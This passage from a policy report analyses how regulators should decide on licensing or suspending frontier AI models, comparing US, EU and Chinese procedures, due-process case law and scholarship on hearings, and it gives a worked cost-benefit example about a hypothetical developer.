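| Main cost of a slow decision | Lost sales and later access | Longer exposure to a dangerous model |

A late decision can also be expensive for European businesses. If the Commission recalled a model after a year, hospitals, banks and software companies might have to rebuild products that depended on it. In China, by contrast, companies cannot build on a service that is still waiting for its filing number. The Commission can reduce the disruption to businesses by imposing interim measures early, but then the developer starts losing sales before officials finish investigating.

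## When a shorter procedure is justified

China keeps a new AI service closed while officials test it, and the European Union leaves a model on sale while investigating it. The table compares these two procedures with the old and new American ones.

| Decision | Default while the agency decides | Hearing | Record | Deadline | Time taken | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabrook cooling water (EPA) | No discharge | Formal, then written comments | Hearing transcript and exhibits | None | 4 years 9 months, including two lawsuits | Sent back in 1978, upheld in 1979 |
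| Kemmerer reactor (NRC) | No reactor construction | Mandatory but uncontested | Staff's safety and environmental reviews | Staff's own schedule | 23 months | Only for admitted parties |
| Utah fuel store (NRC) | No storage | Contested | Evidence before the licensing board | None | 8 years 3 months | Only for admitted parties |
| Pittsburgh cellular licence (FCC) | No second network | Paper hearing | Written evidence from three applicants | Eight-month target | 21 months | Upheld in 1985 |
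| New drug (FDA) | No sales | Very rare | Company's data and staff reviews | Goal of 6 or 10 months | 19 months on average in 2001 | After a refusal |
| Makena withdrawal (FDA) | Sales continue | Three days | Trial data and hearing record | None | 30 months from the proposal | After the final order |
| Encryption code (State, then Commerce) | No posting online | None | Application papers | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | Almost 7 years to an appeals ruling | Constitutional claims only |
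| Fable 5 controls (Commerce) | Model unavailable | None | Unpublished | None | 18 days | Very limited |
| Suspension under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model suspended | Ruling within 30 days of a request | Secretary's evidence, disclosed at the hearing | 45 days for a provisional order | Not in force | After a final order |
| Chatbot filing (China) | Closed to the public | None in the Guangzhou guide | Safety report and official tests | None in the guide | 3 to 6 months, by one estimate | Possible in principle |
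| Model restriction (EU) | Model stays on sale | Written reply, with at least 10 working days to prepare it | Commission's file | None overall | No order yet | General Court, about 18 months |

A decision made without a hearing can still be slow. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days without a hearing, but Bernstein, who also had none, waited almost seven years. The FCC's paper hearing in Pittsburgh took nearly as long as the whole Kemmerer review. These cases differ too much to show how much time a hearing adds, so the choice of procedure has to rest partly on reasoning about what each step is for.

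### The constitutional minimum

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. The leading case on how much procedure this requires is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when, in 1972, a state agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and decided that he could work again. He disputed this by letter, but his benefits stopped that summer. He could get a trial-like hearing only afterwards, and people in his position waited more than a year for the result. He argued that the government had to hold the hearing before it stopped his benefits.

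The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. He would get back pay if he won his hearing, so the harm he faced was going without the income while he waited. The majority thought he probably needed that income less than people on welfare, who in 1970 had won the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, and a family that became too poor to live without them could apply for other government help. Doctors could explain his condition in writing, and his representative could see the file and respond to it. Earlier hearings would also cost money, since almost everyone would ask for one to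 keep the payments coming.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Claimants won 58.6% of one group of appeals, but the government calculated an overall reversal rate of 3.3%. An AI agency would have similar trouble measuring its mistakes. If only developers with strong cases appealed, their success rate would be little evidence of how often the unchallenged refusals were wrong.

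Justice Brennan's dissent noted that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not have undone that. A developer is worse off than Eldridge in one respect, because the government normally would not compensate it for sales lost during a mistaken suspension. This strengthens the developer's claim to an early hearing, but the danger of leaving a harmful model online weakens it.

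The Court also said that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. This works for millions of benefit claims, but it is much harder to apply to a handful of frontier developers, because every case may be unusual. The constitutional claim is probably weaker for a company seeking its first licence than for one about to lose its licence.

### The most important parts of a hearing

An agency can hold a hearing with less procedure than a full trial. In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, listed the parts of a hearing in rough order of importance. The list starts with an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and a chance to argue against it. According to Ballotpedia, it also includes the right to present evidence, know the opposing evidence and cross-examine witnesses; a decision based only on the evidence presented;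 a lawyer; and a record of the proceedings.

The first few items on the list take little time. An agency can send a developer its reasons and evidence in a day and read the reply within a week. Cross-examination takes longer because the parties must find witnesses, prepare them and agree on dates. An agency in a hurry should therefore drop items from the bottom of the list first. In June, Commerce instead cut from the top, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and only verbal evidence. The FRONTIER Act would greatly improve notice and evidence but not the tribunal, because the Secretary who issued the order would also judge it.

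The *Mathews* majority borrowed another of Friendly's points, that protecting people with weak claims uses up money that could have gone to people with strong ones. In an AI agency, the scarce resource would be skilled staff. An engineer who spends two weeks preparing to testify about one model has less time to test others.

### Which steps help with technical questions

Boyer's *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings* (1972) examines how well such hearings handle scientific and economic disputes. It compares procedures on accuracy, efficiency and acceptability (whether the people affected see the process as legitimate). As an example of inefficiency, one railway merger case produced almost 50,000 pages of testimony. The article relies on arguments and examples, and does not measure how often each procedure produced a better decision.

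Boyer was most doubtful about trials for what the legal theorist Lon Fuller called "polycentric" problems, in which each possible answer affects many groups in different ways. A decision on how far to clean up a river, for example, affects jobs, prices, health and wildlife. The agency has to find an acceptable trade-off among these effects, whereas a judge can apply a rule to proven facts.

Licensing an AI model can raise both factual and polycentric questions. A laboratory can test whether the model helps people make a pathogen, but a witness cannot prove whether its benefits justify that danger. An agency would do better to settle the second question in a general rule, after public comment, than to argue it again for each model.

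There is some disagreement about when a shorter procedure is justified. Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who suggested in 1972 that legal procedures work best on questions that sound scientific but that science cannot answer. A hearing can at least make experts admit which of their conclusions go beyond the evidence and rest on their own judgement.

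Lawyers and scientists also disagreed about cross-examination. Critics told Boyer that it was slow and seldom exposed mistakes in expert evidence, and that some scientists refused to take part. Its defenders replied that it uncovered conditions an expert had left out of a written report, and that experts were more careful when they expected questions. Cross-examination might also be the only way for a group that could not afford its own study to challenge someone else's study. It would often be the only way in AI, because outsiders cannot run a developer's unreleased model.

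If officials claim that a jailbreak works, the most useful step is to let the developer and a neutral laboratory try to repeat it. An afternoon of questioning the tester might then be enough to show how many attempts failed and how much expert help the successful one needed.

Hearings are less useful for predictions, such as whether criminals will adopt a new hacking tool. Boyer quotes an appeals court's remark in an airline case that for such forecasts "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings". But if a model is dangerous, an attack might happen in the first month. A limited release to trusted testers would provide some experience at lower risk.

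The timing of a hearing can matter as much as its form. Boyer described reactor hearings held after the company and the agency's staff had spent a long time negotiating the design. Neither wanted to reopen it, so some opponents tried only to delay the project. A hearing held after an AI model is finished could have the same problem.

Scientists can also run the hearing themselves. The FDA twice tried a public board of inquiry, a panel of scientists that followed the customs of scientific debate. ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended more experiments with such boards. Some people thought the boards' opinions were not worth the cost, but ACUS attributed much of the cost and delay to management problems that the agency could fix.

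### A formula for delay and error

Every extra step has a price, and the improvement usually gets smaller as the procedure gets longer. Boyer suggested, as an illustration, that going from 80% to 90% certainty on a technical question might double the cost of deciding it. An added procedure is worthwhile if

A shorter procedure is justified when the longer one would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The expected harm prevented is the reduction in the chance of a false approval multiplied by the harm a false approval would cause, plus the reduction in the chance of a false refusal multiplied by the harm a false refusal would cause. The cost is the number of days of delay multiplied by the cost per day, plus the cost of the procedure itself.

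This resembles *Mathews*, but it counts harm to the public and counts the cost of delay separately. In an example with invented numbers, Larch AI has finished a model, and its regulator has already run the basic tests. Releasing the model by mistake would cause $20 billion of harm, and refusing it by mistake would cost $2 billion. Each day of delay costs Larch and its users $10 million.

The regulator can add a ten-day exchange of written evidence or a 30-day hearing with witnesses. The hearing finds slightly more mistakes.

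| | Ten-day written exchange | 30-day hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in chance of false approval | 0.75 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Drop in chance of false refusal | 1.5 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Harm avoided | $180 million | $240 million |
| Cost of delay | $100 million | $300 million |
| Cost of the procedure | $2 million | $5 million |
| Net result | $78 million gain | $65 million loss |

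The written exchange is the better choice here. The hearing would avoid another $60 million of harm, but its extra 20 days would cost $200 million.

The result depends heavily on the circumstances. In the next table, each row changes one thing.

| Change | Ten-day written exchange | 30-day hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Larch can do either during training, with no delay to release | $178 million gain | $235 million gain |
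| Updates make 10% of the exchange's findings and half of the hearing's findings out of date | $60 million gain | $185 million loss |
| Larch will publish the weights, so a false approval causes $100 billion of harm | $678 million gain | $735 million gain |

The full hearing becomes the better choice if it takes place during training, because nobody is waiting for it, but some of the evidence does not exist yet at that stage.

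A stale record weakens the case for a full hearing, because Larch still pays for every day of it but half of what the agency learns is about a model that nobody will use. The record from a short procedure also becomes stale if Larch updates the model the day after approval, so the agency would need to repeat the tests as well as shorten the process.

A longer procedure is easier to justify when the harm is irreversible, because the regulator can correct a mistaken refusal a month later but cannot recall published weights. With these numbers, the hearing is better than the written exchange once the harm from a false approval exceeds about $77 billion.

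### Suspending a model after release

Now suppose Larch's hosted model is already on sale when a tester reports a way around its safeguards. Officials think there is a one-in-five chance that the flaw is as serious as the report claims. If it is, attackers will cause $100 million of damage a day, so the expected damage is $20 million a day. Taking the model offline costs Larch and its users $10 million a day.

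Holding a 30-day hearing before suspending the model would lead to $600 million of expected damage. Suspending the model first and then holding the same hearing would cost $300 million in lost service, so the regulator should suspend first. If the chance of a serious flaw were only one in twenty, the expected damage would fall to $150 million, and the hearing should come first. The two options cost the same when the chance is one in ten.

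Once the model is offline, each extra day of hearing costs Larch and its users $10 million. If a ten-day hearing were as accurate as a 30-day one, it would save them $200 million. The officials have no such financial reason to hurry, so the law has to give them one.

The case for acting first is weaker if Larch has already published the weights. An order would stop new downloads but not the use of existing copies. If the order prevented only a tenth of the damage, acting at once would save $2 million a day, so the regulator would lose much less by hearing from Larch first.

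### Problems with the numbers

Nobody has reliable figures for most of this formula, and the drop in errors is the hardest part to estimate. Even with hundreds of drugs to compare, the Carpenter studies produced only a very wide range for the extra risk near a deadline. The cost of delay is easier to estimate, and Hausman tried to do so for cellular telephones.

Boyer warned that users of numerical models tend to count whatever is easy to count. An AI agency would have good figures for lost sales and poor ones for attacks prevented, which could lead it to cut procedures too far. It could also make the opposite mistake, because a large enough guess about a catastrophe would justify almost any delay. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption determines the result than for deciding whether to shorten a procedure.

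### The case for each approach

Supporters of fuller hearings argue that such hearings find errors and make decisions more legitimate. Schuck wrote in *Litigation, Bargaining, and Regulation* that adversary procedures give people a strong incentive to produce facts and attack the other side's. The people affected are also the most likely to know what matters. Utah's challenge over jet crashes is a good example. But a hearing needs an opponent with time, money and access to the evidence, and Kemmerer had no such opponent.

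Other people prefer written review with deadlines. Test logs and code are easier to study on paper than to describe aloud, much like the medical reports in *Mathews*, and a deadline limits how long an applicant must wait. This approach relies on the agency having enough good staff to question the evidence themselves. Without them, a deadline may lead to a careless approval or a refusal issued only to close the file.

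The remaining option is to act immediately and hold a prompt hearing afterwards. This avoids the problem with Makena, which stayed on sale while the company contested the evidence. *Mathews* supports this approach, at least where the loss is temporary, but the Court accepted a wait of more than a year. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be much faster, though a late ruling could still prolong the suspension.

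### Bagley's case against procedure

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that American lawyers put too much faith in procedure and that administrative law "could achieve more by doing less." Lawyers usually defend "proceduralism", his term for all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past before it can act, as a source of legitimacy and a protection against "capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Bagley accepts that procedure can help with both, but thinks the benefits are exaggerated and that it sometimes undermines legitimacy or makes capture worse.

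He mainly argues that no level of procedure is neutral. If an agency must hold hearings and survive lawsuits before it can regulate, every extra step benefits the companies that would lose from regulation. His example is a Republican bill that would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important new rules. Democrats said the bill would block protections for workers and the environment, but few of them asked whether existing procedures did the same.

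Licensing changes who benefits from a slow procedure. Bagley mostly discusses agencies that must act to restrict a company. Under a licence requirement, the company cannot start until the agency acts, so a slow procedure protects the public from a dangerous model and hurts the developer. Once the model is on sale, a slow suspension procedure helps the developer. The same company could therefore want a short process for licensing and a long one for suspension, and its opponents could want the reverse.

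According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Bagley's argument has won over "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, who worry that rules meant to make government open and accountable have become a barrier to progress. In *The Procedure Fetish*, a summary of the article on the blog Notice & Comment, Bagley called the article more polemical than most of his work.

In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs (2019) replied that Bagley had discussed what the law should require without explaining where to find the law that already binds agencies. She finds it in the text of the APA. Her reply adds to his argument more than it refutes it. In practice, an agency that thinks a hearing is wasteful still has to hold it if Congress required one, and Congress would have to remove the requirement.

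Schuck's defence of adversary procedures, written decades earlier, is a more direct challenge to Bagley. If affected people know things that officials do not, removing their chance to speak makes decisions faster but less informed. Bagley could answer that an agency can consult them without a legal duty to do so, but an agency is least likely to consult the people it wants to ignore.

Bagley points out that agencies with fewer procedures would still answer to Congress and the president. He admitted in 2019 that it might be a bad time to say so, but wrote that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." Trump has since returned to office, and in summer 2026 his administration took Fable offline with a letter. Presidential control is a weak protection if the fear is that a president will favour one developer over another. Critics of the Fable decision asked for notice and published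 reasons, which are much less burdensome than the long rulemakings Bagley had in mind.

### Disagreements over facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments. An agency could decide some applications through a written exchange and similar ones through a hearing, then compare the mistakes that later came to light. It could record how many days each step took and how often a model update made earlier tests useless. It could also check how often a later investigation confirmed the danger that had prompted an emergency suspension. Because there are so few frontier models, gathering this evidence would take a long time, and the worst mistakes might be too rare to compare.

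Evidence could also show whether people trust a decision more after a public hearing, but not whether they deserve a hearing that will not change the result. Those who think the government owes people an explanation before it harms them will want at least a short hearing in every case, while those who care only about results will drop hearings if they don't uncover errors.

The harm figures in the formula also contain value judgements. Two officials might agree that a month's delay would postpone a useful medical tool and slightly reduce the chance of an attack, but disagree about how many patients' lives that reduction is worth. They might also disagree about who should bear the risk while nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. A developer will say that the government should prove the danger before it stops a sale, and a person living with the risk may say that the developer should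 prove the model safe.
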